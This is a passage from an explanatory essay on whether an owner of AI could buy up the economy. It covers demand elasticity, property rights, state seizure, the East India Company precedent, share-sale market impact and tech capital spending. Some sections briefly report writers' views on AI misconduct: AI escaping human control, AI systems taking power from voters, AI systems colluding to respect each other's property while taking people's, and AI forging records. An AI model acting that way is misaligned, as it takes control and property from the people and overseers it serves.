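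Innovation might also concentrate on the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that firms have the strongest incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. If a shortage of welders is delaying new power stations, the most profitable invention is a welding robot. He also suggests modelling AI as a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. But he doesn't build such a model, and acknowledges that extensions are easier to suggest than to build.

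Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) likewise argues that automation will arrive earlier than Jones assumes. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. The forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about when automation will arrive and how strong bottlenecks will be, and there is little direct evidence on either.

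Arguments that rely on "robots building robots" can also assume more than they make clear. Albrecht points out that the phrase might mean that machines need fewer human operators, mine their own materials and generate their own power, are cheaper to install and replace, or can move to wherever returns are highest. Each would increase the amount of capital. Only robots that supplied their own materials and power would directly address the bottlenecks that remain once labour is no longer scarce, and they would still need sites to mine.

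Land and minerals would be the likely bottleneck in an economy full of robots. Owners of natural resources now receive only around 5% of world income, according to an estimate that Trammell and Patel cite, and their share shows little sign of rising. Trammell and Patel think it could approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually covered the world, but that might take a long time. An owner of robots could therefore accumulate a great deal of wealth before landowners captured the gains.

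A second answer is that an owner can buy the scarce assets before spending shifts towards them. Growiec and his co-authors similarly found that owners of AI software would have to acquire physical capital to keep a large share of income. Early buying works best if sellers do not see the change coming. If the owner of a $1 billion power station expects its income to triple soon, she will ask for nearly $3 billion. An AI company might know more than she does about what its next models can do. It could also benefit if investors overestimate its future income, because it can then exchange overpriced shares for real assets, and its new shareholders will bear the loss when AI prices fall.

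Finally, a monopolist need not let prices fall. Competing suppliers each gain by selling more, even though together they push the price down, but a single supplier can choose to sell less. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, an owner who controlled all digital output and halved it would raise digital output's share of spending from 10% to 18%. Total output would fall by about 9%, but her real income would still be about two thirds higher. So a low elasticity protects everyone else when AI companies compete, but gives a monopolist more power over them.

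A monopolist's price still cannot exceed what customers would pay to get the work done another way. If a human engineer costs $100,000 a year and an equivalent AI costs $1,000 to run, competition would push the price towards $1,000, while a monopolist might charge $90,000. As more engineers lost their jobs and accepted lower pay, the monopolist would have to charge less too. Customers could also return to older software or open models if these did the work well enough. The market on OpenRouter is far from this kind of monopoly, since it has many suppliers and the leader changes often.

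### Whether anyone can measure the elasticity

If AI suppliers compete, the dispute is mostly about how easily the output of AI and robots can replace whatever remains scarce. If this elasticity of substitution is well above 1, the share of income going to the owners of AI and robots could keep growing. If it is below 1, their share would shrink unless machines kept taking over new work.

Early estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI services are close to 1, the level at which a price cut leaves total spending unchanged. In the 2025 version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues put the short-run elasticity just above 1, so a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by slightly more than 1%. At 1.1, a thousandfold fall in price would only double spending. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster, and was more than three times as high in the third quarter of 2026 alone as in all of 2025.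 Most of that growth must have come from better models, new uses and new customers, which a short-run price elasticity doesn't capture.

A single assumption can also move an estimate of the elasticity from below 1 to above 1. Lisk (2026) studied demand for groups of models on OpenRouter, which required a guess about how many potential purchases did not happen. Lowering the assumed size of the market from 2 times to 1.5 times a baseline raised the average elasticity from about 0.78 to about 1.10 (ignoring the minus sign). These figures describe a choice between groups of models, not between AI and steel, but they show how much the answer could vary. In the spending formula, an elasticity of 0.78 would reduce the digital share from 10% to about 3% after a 100-fold increase in relative output, while 1.10 would raise it to about 14%. Even a millionfold increase would raise it only to about 28%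 at 1.10.

So the elasticity would probably have to be much higher than these estimates for digital output alone to buy up the economy. It might rise that far. Today's estimates come from an economy in which AI does almost no physical work, and Coey doubts that parameters fitted to the past few decades will hold as AI improves. An elasticity estimated from small price changes may also be a poor guide to the effects of a hundredfold change in quantity.

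Rising AI revenue can't settle the question yet either. A new product's share of spending starts near zero and usually grows while people are finding uses for it, even if it shrinks later. Computers' share of American business income was still growing in the late 1990s, just before its long decline.

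## The view that governments and force, not wealth, would decide who is in control

Arguments about prices and elasticities depend on the assumption that whoever pays for an asset, such as a power station, gets to keep it. Some writers expect this assumption to fail before one owner could buy up the economy. They think governments would tax, regulate or seize the owner's assets, unless the owner gained power over the government first.

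### Who enforces a property right

Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, sets out the basic argument in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. A property right is often just a row in a database that a state or company maintains. The right protects the owner only if the state has enough force, can detect violations and is willing to enforce the rules impartially. Economists who take secure property for granted are therefore also assuming that the state will meet these conditions.

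Suppose a company owns most of a country's power stations and parliament votes to take them. If the police obey parliament, the company's legal title won't keep them out. But if the stations run on software that the company controls from abroad, the government may get the buildings without being able to produce any electricity.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, applies this argument to Trammell and Patel. He thinks they implicitly assume that private property will be respected forever and on any scale, even for people who own galaxies. He finds this especially odd in an essay that recommends heavy taxes on wealth. If voters still controlled the government as inequality became extreme, he expects they would tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If voters had lost control, the outcome would depend on whoever had taken it, which he thinks would probably be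 the AI systems.

A reader of *Dos Capital* added that inequality can weaken property rights, because people with no stake in the existing system stop supporting the laws that protect owners. An owner might therefore become less secure as she got richer. Neither Mowshowitz nor the reader estimates how rich she could become before a government acted.

Ben Thompson thinks the scenario contradicts itself. In Stratechery, he calls it odd that AI could become so capable while people still controlled it and the property laws of 2025 still applied. He finds it more realistic that such AI would escape human control, and he expects ideas about property to change considerably if abundance arrives. This objection is stronger against Trammell and Patel, who are writing about the next century, than against Davidson's scenario, because a company might use AI that still follows instructions to overtake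 everyone else within a few years, before lawmakers had rewritten much property law.

The law might also change to let AI systems own property. Guive Assadi, interviewed by Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), has proposed this to give them a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz replies that AI systems would then end up with all the capital. They might also agree to respect one another's property while taking people's.

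### Landowners and industrialists

Owners could also lose control without anyone seizing their assets. In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge expects AI systems to take over most of the economic power that human owners have now, even if peace and the rule of law hold. He compares these owners to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital in pre-industrial societies and controlled their governments. Industrialists who started with far less overtook the aristocracy within 100 to 200 years of the start of the Industrial Revolution.

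Millidge explains this partly by what each side knew. Farm yields were predictable, so landowners could work out what a tenant was able to pay and charge nearly all of it as rent. Factories produced much more per acre, and industrialists knew better than landowners what a site was worth to their business. Landowners also competed with one another, so industrialists paid the market price for land, kept the remaining profit and built more factories. The landowners could have invested in industry, but much of the growth came from new firms that needed little outside money. Those who did invest had limited influence over managers who understood the business better.

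Millidge adds that if incumbents let even 1% of the value go to newcomers in each round of growth, their share will eventually shrink towards zero. At that rate, their share would take 69 rounds to halve. But he thinks incumbents today probably keep less than half of the value, and even if they kept half, their share would fall below 0.1% after ten rounds.

He uses the case to warn that humanity could lose out to AI. But a single owner whose AI company buys up factories resembles the industrialists more than the landowners. The aristocrats controlled the government and the industrialists still overtook them, which counts against the view that whoever runs the state decides who is in control. The company could still end up like the landowners if the next valuable kind of capital is one it doesn't own.

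Readers disputed the history in Millidge's essay. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this overlooks the families who lost everything, and that conquest, land reform and revolution were the usual results of industrialisation. If so, force caused much of what Millidge attributes to economics. None of these readers gave figures for what happened to a typical landowning family.

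Another reader pointed out that the aristocrats would have kept their position if a matching share of the industrialists had worked loyally for them. An owner whose AI systems reliably follow her instructions would have nearly the same advantage. Her systems could understand new industries as well as anyone else's, and they would not keep the profits.

### The state as a check on the owner

Carvalho (2025) notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that governments nationalised factories or placed them under state control during major wars. He expects AI to concern national security in peacetime too, because it can help design and operate weapons.

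American politicians are already discussing public ownership of AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that in June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Three days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to transfer half the shares of the largest AI firms to a public fund. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said he had spent six months telling other executives "we're going to be nationalized".

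The government can also pressure a large company without passing a law. In August 2025, Trump called for the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel to resign. Days later he announced that Intel had agreed to give the government a 10% stake, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Cato Institute, a think tank, counted roughly 20 companies with government stakes in June 2026 and 41 later in the year. By February, the government had committed only about $10 billion to them, most of it to Intel.

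Holding shares in a company is different from restraining it, and the government has been cautious about restraining AI companies. The week Trump spoke of taking stakes, he signed an executive order that only asked AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release.

Governments may also find it easier to take over a company in trouble than a successful one. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue for nationalizing companies that investors have abandoned. An owner close to dominating the economy, by contrast, could offer voters cheap goods and officials a large source of tax revenue, and she could pay for a long legal fight.

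Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, prefers to keep development private. In his "open global investment" model, companies open to investors worldwide build AGI under government rules, with stronger government assurances than they have now. This would make seizure less likely, but investors would still depend on the government to keep its promises.

### How an owner could capture the state

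A company's owner has a reason to influence whoever has the power to seize it. Paul Graham, a technology investor whom Mowshowitz quotes, lists the familiar methods: tilting elections, paying bribes for pardons and buying news media. Graham used to say that technology billionaires didn't do such things, but now says only that they rarely do.

An owner can also give the government a share of the profits. According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, puts the proposed share at 5% of each leading AI company. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* suggests that a small stake could serve as "political insurance" for a company.

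A 5% stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $150 billion at their November 2026 valuations. If a competition case reduced both valuations by a fifth, the government would lose $30 billion on paper with that stake, or $300 billion if it owned half the shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* also objects to such stakes, citing Adam Smith's warnings about the original company. But a large stake with voting rights could let the government overrule the owner, so the effect of a stake depends partly on which side controls the board.

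Dependence on the company's services could restrict a government more than shared profits do. In Carvalho's scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to absorb businesses in energy, logistics and other industries, then become partners of the state because of security concerns. Eventually they can cut off a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. A tax office that runs on a company's models, for example, might struggle to collect a tax that the company refuses to pay.

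Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme. It also requires that rivals find it hard to catch up with the leading companies, since a government with several good suppliers could switch.

A state that remains independent can still fail to protect people if it can't tell what is happening. Suppose the majority owner of a company has her AI lawyers arrange for another of her firms to buy out the small shareholders at a low price. The shareholders can sue, but to win they have to notice the scheme, understand it and prove it, perhaps with records that AI could have forged. This would weaken their property rights but not hers.

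Automated force could give an owner the most direct control over a state. Rulers now need soldiers and police officers willing to obey. Trammell and Patel note that a robotic military would obey its commanders even if they had no popular support, which could make revolutions much easier to suppress. If a company supplied the robots and kept control of their software, the company's owner might really command them.

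### The power to produce and the power to destroy

Some economists and historians have argued that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to workers who could organise. On this view, people would lose their political power once the economy no longer needed their work. Trammell and Patel reply that real power can come from being "necessary for production" or from being "sufficient for destruction". Miners who can stop a mine by striking have the first kind of power, while someone who can wreck an automated mine has the second, even though the mine doesn't need his work.

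Trammell and Patel expect destructive power to remain widespread, partly because AI may help more people do great damage. They hope societies can leave people with enough of it to demand a say in laws and the use of resources, but not enough to cause a global catastrophe. They compare this to going to the gym, which replaced some of the exercise people used to get from physical work. But they don't describe how to do this, and a society where many people could cause a catastrophe would be dangerous for everyone.

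Kulveit expects the opposite, in a comment that Mowshowitz endorses. He thinks people's share of useful military power would fall to zero along with their share of capital, so their threats would stop working and they would lose control of the state. The disagreement is partly about whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, and neither side offers evidence on that.

The same distinction applies to a government facing a dominant company. A government that cannot run the company's factories may still be able to bomb them. That threat could deter the company from invading, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from the far richer United States. The threat would be less useful in a dispute over electricity prices, because few governments would bomb the power stations that supply their own hospitals.

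### The East India Company

The British East India Company is the best-known example of a private company that gained state powers. As The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* recounts, Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade in the Indian Ocean on 31 December 1600. It gained the right to mint money for the Crown 77 years later, and by 1765 it was collecting taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa with the help of its own army.

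The Company's men also used their gains to buy estates and land when they returned to Britain, according to Talking Points Memo, and the public disliked these "nabobs". Some also bought seats in Parliament.

Parliament took control of the Company in stages.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1773 | The Company needed a £1.4 million loan from the government, and the Regulating Act placed its Indian territories under a governor-general and council named by Parliament |
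| 1784 | Pitt's India Act gave a board of ministers authority over how the Company governed India |
| 1813 | The Company lost its monopoly on trade with India, except in tea, but kept its monopoly on trade with China |
| 1833 | Parliament ended its commercial business but let it go on governing India |
| 1858 | After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territories and army |
| 1874 | The Company was dissolved |

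The East India Company had well over 200,000 soldiers by 1857, yet it could not defy Parliament. Its directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain, and its legal powers came from a charter that Parliament could change or decline to renew. This supports the view that an owner's home government can win even against a company with an army.

The Company was weak at the decisive moments, however. It needed money in 1773 and British troops to put down the rebellion in 1857. An owner whose robots built and guarded more robots might not need outside money or troops.

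The Company's influence also delayed the takeover. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had spent heavily on bribes while seeking to renew its charter. In 1783 it helped defeat a bill that would have put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament.

The East India Company's shareholders kept their wealth when they lost control. An 1833 Act guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year out of Indian revenues, and the government later redeemed each £100 of stock for £200. A government may therefore find it easier to take control from owners if it pays them well.

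The outcome was very different for Indians. The Company had defeated or subordinated one Indian state after another, and in 1858 control passed to the British Crown instead of returning to those states. An AI company might likewise dominate countries that depend on its services, even if it could not resist its home government. Those countries would have to rely on that government to restrain the company, and it might prefer to share in the company's power.

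William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books about the Company, sees a similar danger in today's technology companies. According to Common Dreams, he says governments still have the means to take apart entrenched corporate power but lack "the political nerve to use them". Governments might also have much less time to act than Parliament did. Eleven years passed between the Acts of 1773 and 1784. If a company's physical capital doubled every year, as Davidson estimates it could just after AGI, it would grow about 2,000-fold in that time.

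## Can paper wealth be exchanged at its quoted price?

A government can seize an owner's power stations only after she has acquired some. To acquire them, she needs other people to accept her shares as payment, or buy them for cash, at close to the quoted price. Small shareholders can count on this because their orders are tiny compared with a day's trading, but a founder who holds a fifth of a large company can't.

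### Why a large sale lowers the price

At any moment, only a few buyers are offering to pay the latest price. Once a seller has used up their offers, she has to accept lower ones. Large investors therefore split an order into many small pieces and trade them over minutes or days, but the price still tends to drift down as they sell. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that studies since the early 1980s have found roughly the same relationship between the size of an order and the change in price:

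I = Y × σ × √(Q/V).

I is the change in price between the start and end of the order. σ is the daily volatility, or the typical size of a day's price change. Q is the number of shares in the order, V is the number that trade on an average day, and Y is a constant of about 1. Researchers call this formula the square-root law of market impact.

The table applies the formula to a share with a daily volatility of 2%, with Y set to 1. Because the price falls gradually, the seller's average loss is two thirds of the final fall. The last column assumes her sales make up a tenth of each day's trading.

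| Size of the sale | Final fall in price | Average loss to the seller | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a day's volume | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1 day |
| One day's volume | 2% | 1.3% | 2 weeks |
| Ten days' volume | 6% | 4% | 5 months |
| A hundred days' volume | 20% | 13% | 4 years |

Under the square-root law, large sales lower the price much less than they would if the effect were proportional to the size of the order. If it were proportional, a sale a hundred times as large would have a hundred times the effect, and selling ten days' volume would lower the price by 63% instead of 6%. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) compared the two forms using about half a billion Apple trading events over 178 days. The square root fitted clearly better, with Y between 0.63 and 0.77, which means that selling ten days' volume would lower the price by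 4–5%. Vasaikar had to reconstruct the large orders from anonymous trades, but when he shuffled the buy and sell labels, the direction of the price change became unpredictable, as it should if the orders caused the change.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in very different markets. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, support it with a complete survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and *Market Impact* (2022) cites evidence from Bitcoin. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) used Tokyo data that identify individual traders, and concluded that trading itself moves the price, whatever the trader knows. If so, a founder's sales would lower the price even if everyone believed she was selling only to buy a port.

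All this evidence comes from orders far smaller than a founder's stake. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the law works well for orders of about 0.1% to 10% of a day's volume and less well outside that range. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) found the same law over a 10,000-fold range of order sizes, but it used artificial orders assembled from real trades, and the results for the smallest orders were noisy. The law's form is also uncertain. A large study reviewed in *Order flow and price formation* (2021) found that a logarithmic formula fitted better, which would mean a smaller effect for very large orders. Selling ten days' volume is a hundred times the top of the range in *Co-impact*, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations.

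Suppose a founder owns 20% of a company worth $2 trillion, in which $10 billion of shares trade every day. Her $400 billion stake equals 40 days' volume. If these estimates are roughly right, selling it would lower the price by about 13%, and she would receive around $366 billion, less than a tenth below its quoted value. But if her sales made up a tenth of daily trading, they would take about 19 months.

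If the founder is in a race, the delay matters more than the discount. In the version of his scenario that Davidson finds most plausible, a company starts with about $250 billion of physical capital and has a six-month lead. The founder could raise only about $120 billion in that time. She could sell faster, but other investors would notice that the person who knows the company best was rushing to sell, and they might offer much less than the formula predicts.

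### Selling new shares to buyers found in advance

A company that needs a lot of cash quickly can arrange the buyers before it sells. In June 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that it would raise $80 billion this way. Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway agreed to buy $10 billion of the shares, paying $351.81 for each Class A share, 6.5% less than that day's closing price of $376.37, according to CNA's *Alphabet plans to raise $80 billion for AI goals*. Alphabet's shares fell 2% after the announcement. The company then increased the sale to $85 billion, which Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, called the largest stock offering ever at the time.

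Alphabet planned to sell $40 billion of the shares gradually, and expected to spend about $30 billion of the proceeds on taxes on its employees' share awards rather than on data centres, according to Verdict's *Alphabet plans $80bn equity raise as Berkshire invests $10bn* (2026).

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a similar plan in October. It first sought $95 billion and soon raised the target to $97.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia, AMD to invest $4 billion in Meta*. Two of the buyers, Nvidia and AMD, also supply Meta's chips. Their $4 billion is small compared with the roughly $110 billion of chips that Meta agreed in February to buy from them, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026). As part of its agreement, AMD gave Meta the right to acquire about 10% of AMD's shares, which shows that a large enough customer can gain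 part of a supplier by placing an order.

Investors' willingness to finance such plans can change quickly. At the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet alone fell 13%, or about $500 billion, in one session. Investors were worried about AI spending, among other things, so the companies' plans to acquire physical capital helped reduce the value of the shares they might use to pay for it.

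### Paying with shares

A buyer who pays with shares doesn't need to find anyone with cash. In August 2026, SpaceX bought Anysphere, which makes the AI coding assistant Cursor, for $60 billion in new shares. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX's $60 Billion Cursor Deal Comes With a Twist* quotes an analyst who said that going public had given SpaceX "a premium currency". When the companies signed the agreement in June, SpaceX shares had just risen from $135 to $192 in two trading days. That rise reduced the number of shares needed to pay $60 billion from about 444 million to about 312 million.

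Cursor's former owners may eventually sell their SpaceX shares, which would lower the price. All of SpaceX's shareholders would bear that loss, but SpaceX would still own Cursor. Elon Musk would also keep control of SpaceX, because he holds nearly all the votes through a special class of shares.

A seller who is paid in shares has to believe that they are worth their price, or at least that someone else will pay it. A seller who is wrong bears part of the loss from the buyer's mistake, as Time Warner's shareholders did after they accepted AOL's stock.

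### AOL and Time Warner

America Online (AOL) connected people to the internet, mostly over telephone lines. Time Warner owned film studios, magazines, television channels including CNN, and cable networks. On 10 January 2000 they agreed to merge in a deal worth about $182 billion in stock and debt (Johnson, 2000, *That's AOL folks…*). Time Warner had roughly five times AOL's revenue, but investors valued AOL much more highly because they expected the internet to keep growing fast.

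Each AOL share became one share in the new company, AOL Time Warner, and each Time Warner share became 1.5. ABC News' *AOL Buys Time Warner for $162 billion* valued the offer at about $108 per Time Warner share, compared with $64.75 before the announcement. AOL offered a premium of about 67%, and its shareholders still received 55% of the combined company, compared with about two thirds if there had been no premium. If the companies had divided the shares in proportion to revenue, AOL's shareholders would have received only about a sixth.

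Time Warner's shares rose 39% that day but closed at $90, below $108. Some of the gap probably came from the risk that regulators would block the merger and from investors' suspicion that AOL's shares would not hold their price.

The suspicion was justified. Internet companies' share prices fell sharply during the year regulators took to approve the merger. But the agreement had fixed the number of shares, not their value, so AOL's shareholders still received 55% of the combined company. In the Cursor deal, the number of shares depended on SpaceX's average price over the seven trading days before completion. If that average had been half as high, SpaceX would have had to issue twice as many shares.

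AOL Time Warner lost nearly $99 billion in 2002, mostly because it had to write down the value of its businesses. It dropped "AOL" from its name the next year and separated from AOL in 2009.

Nearly everyone who kept their shares after the merger lost heavily, but AOL's shareholders would probably have done worse without it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AOL's business had become worthless while Time Warner's kept its pre-merger value of about $97 billion. AOL's former shareholders would have owned $53 billion of that instead of nothing, and Time Warner's former shareholders would have owned the other $44 billion. An owner of overvalued digital wealth can therefore gain from converting it even if its price later collapses.

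AOL's side gained less control than its 55% would suggest. Each company chose half of the new board, according to AWN's *AOL & Time Warner Merge Into New Media Giant* (2000). AOL's Steve Case became chairman, but Time Warner's Gerald Levin became chief executive. Richard Parsons, who had been Time Warner's president, succeeded Levin in 2002, and Case gave up the chairmanship in 2003, leaving people from Time Warner running the business.

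AOL also had many shareholders, so even if it had fully controlled Time Warner, no one person would have controlled the cable networks. A founder with special voting shares, like Musk, could have bought Time Warner the same way and kept the power to choose its managers.

### Borrowing against shares

An owner who borrows against her shares may still have to sell some if their price falls far enough. Suppose the founder who pledged $100 billion of stock to borrow $30 billion for a port has a lender that limits the loan to 50% of the stock's value. She would face a margin call, the lender's demand for repayment or more collateral, if the stock's value fell below $60 billion. At $50 billion, the loan would be 60% of the stock's value. If selling didn't lower the share price further, she could return to 50% by selling $10 billion of shares and repaying that much of the loan.

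But the sale lowers the value of the shares she still holds. Suppose $1 billion of the stock trades each day and its volatility has doubled to 4% because investors are nervous. Under the square-root law, selling $10 billion would lower the price by about 13%. She would raise only $9.2 billion, leaving her with $20.8 billion of debt and shares worth $35 billion. The loan would again be almost 60% of the shares' value. With the smaller constant that Vasaikar found for Apple, the loan would be about 57% of their value, still enough for another margin call.

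She could avoid this by borrowing less. A $10 billion loan against the same $100 billion would still be fully covered after an 80% fall in the price. Borrowing therefore becomes more dangerous as an owner tries to convert a larger share of her wealth.

### Why trading profits stop growing

An owner might try to use AI to make money in financial markets instead of selling shares in an AI company. Market impact limits this too, because a trader who buys shares she expects to rise pushes up the price she pays.

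Suppose a trading system can predict that a price will rise by a fraction e. Under the square-root law, the profit is highest when the order has the size

Q = V × (e/(Yσ))².

If a share's price is predicted to rise 0.5%, its volatility is 2% and $1 billion of it trades each day, the most profitable order is about $62 million. Market impact reduces the expected gain by two thirds, leaving about $100,000. Any larger order makes less money, even if the trader has unlimited cash. These figures exclude the cost of selling the shares.

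If the system could predict a rise of 1%, however, the best order would be four times as large and the profit eight times as large. An AI that predicted prices much better than anyone else might therefore make far more than today's trading funds do. It would probably also change the market, because other traders would learn to copy its trades or refuse to deal with it.

Medallion, the most successful trading fund on record, has stayed small on purpose. The mathematician Jim Simons, who founded the hedge fund company that owns it, Renaissance Technologies, believed that the fund's algorithms would stop working if it became too large. According to Fortune (2024), Medallion stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors altogether in 2005, and paid out profits every year to keep its size at around $10 billion. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives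 a much lower figure of $3.5 billion, but likewise explains that the fund pays out nearly all its profits to stay small.

These payouts prevent compounding. A $10 billion fund that earned 40% a year and reinvested everything would have more than $8 trillion after 20 years. Medallion made about $55 billion over 28 years, according to BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*. SpaceX raised more than that in its initial public offering.

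Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors, and they have done much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained 76% while the outside funds had double-digit losses. Investors withdrew a net $10.1 billion from the outside funds between December 2020 and April 2021, according to The Wealth Advisor (2021). The performance gap fits the idea that the best trades can absorb only a limited amount of money, but size alone may not explain it because the outside funds also use different strategies.

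### What AI and technology companies have bought

Recent acquisitions by the richest technology companies include much larger purchases of software companies than of physical assets.

| Deal | Price and payment | What the buyer gains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Cursor | $60 billion, all in shares | Software: an AI coding assistant and its developers | Completed in August 2026 |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | About $11.9 billion to stockholders, plus up to $1 billion in equity for employees | Software: a platform for sharing AI models | Agreed in September 2026, completion expected in the first half of 2027 |
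| Alphabet and Intersect | $4.75 billion in cash, plus Intersect's debt | Physical: energy and data-centre projects | Completed in March 2026 |

Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, confirms that SpaceX now owns all of Cursor's developer. The Hugging Face figures come from a regulatory filing described in IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and keep supporting other companies' chips, which limits what it can do with the platform if it honors the promise.

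Alphabet's deal to buy Intersect is the clearest case of a technology company buying into the energy industry. Alphabet (2025) announced that it would gain "multiple gigawatts" of energy and data-centre projects in development or under construction. Axios' *Google parent Alphabet buys data center and energy firm in $4.75B deal* (2025) reported that some of Intersect's Texas assets and its existing and planned California projects would go to a separate company backed by Intersect's other investors. Alphabet was therefore mostly buying a way to build new supply faster, and much of the existing supply stayed with other owners.

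Nvidia's largest deal is harder to classify. In December 2025 it paid $20 billion for assets from the AI chip company Groq, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. Groq designs chips that other companies manufacture, so Nvidia probably gained more technology than machinery.

Software accounts for about 94% of the total price of the three deals in the table, not counting Intersect's debt. These deals are only examples, but none resembles a highly valued AI company buying up steelworks or farmland. The only deal paid for entirely in shares exchanged one kind of digital wealth for another.

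### How much they are building

Technology companies acquire far more physical capital by building than by buying other firms. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the latest spending plans of the four largest spenders, and *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports what they paid for property and equipment in the first nine months of the year.

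| Company | Planned for 2026 | Paid from January to September |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $175.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $132 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $106 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $83.1 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $496.7 billion |

The total is close to the $725 billion they had planned after their first-quarter results. It equals about 0.18% of the world's physical capital, which Davidson estimates at $400 trillion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion more. That would bring the share to about 0.2%. A single owner's share is much smaller, since SpaceX, where Musk has nearly all the votes, would add only about 0.02%.

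Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. If annual spending kept rising that fast, it would exceed today's world GDP within nine years. That would require the world economy to grow enormously too, so the current trend can't give the companies a dominant share of physical capital without the kind of robot-driven growth that Davidson describes.

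Much of what they are buying also wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. In the third quarter, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, and they generally last six years. If all four companies had the same mix and kept spending $730 billion a year, about $475 billion of it would go to such equipment. After six years, that $475 billion would all go to replacing old machines, and only buildings and other long-lived assets would keep accumulating.

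So far, the companies have paid for most of this out of income. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies generated $498 billion in cash from operations, only $1.3 billion more than they spent on property and equipment. In the same months of 2025, the difference was $144.3 billion. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in that period, but have since stopped.

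Large AI spenders increasingly need money from outside investors. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and the software company Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In a Bank of America survey that November, just 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, and 52% expected at least one of the large AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. If these investors stop buying new shares and bonds, the companies will have to limit their spending to what customers' payments can fund.

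Having the money doesn't guarantee delivery either. Microsoft lowered its plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Some companies, such as Anthropic, rent capacity instead of owning it. Meta has agreed to pay only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the sites once they are ready.

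## Would a lead in AI last long enough to build an industrial base?

The company in Davidson's scenario must double its physical capital about 8.6 times to grow it from $1 trillion to $400 trillion. Its success depends on how long its lead in AI lasts and how quickly it can double that capital. If nobody else builds anything in the meantime, the longest doubling time that would still be short enough is the length of the lead divided by 8.6.

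Researchers can measure leads in AI from published test results. No economy run by AI and robots exists, so they use data on today's industries to estimate how fast one would double in size.

### How long the best models stay ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into one index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

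A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. If it replaces its best model with a better one every seven weeks, it stays ahead all year, though its lead may be small. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles a similar index, reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been first since 9 June, but that its lead had shrunk from four points to one. The top three models came from three different developers and were within three points of one another.

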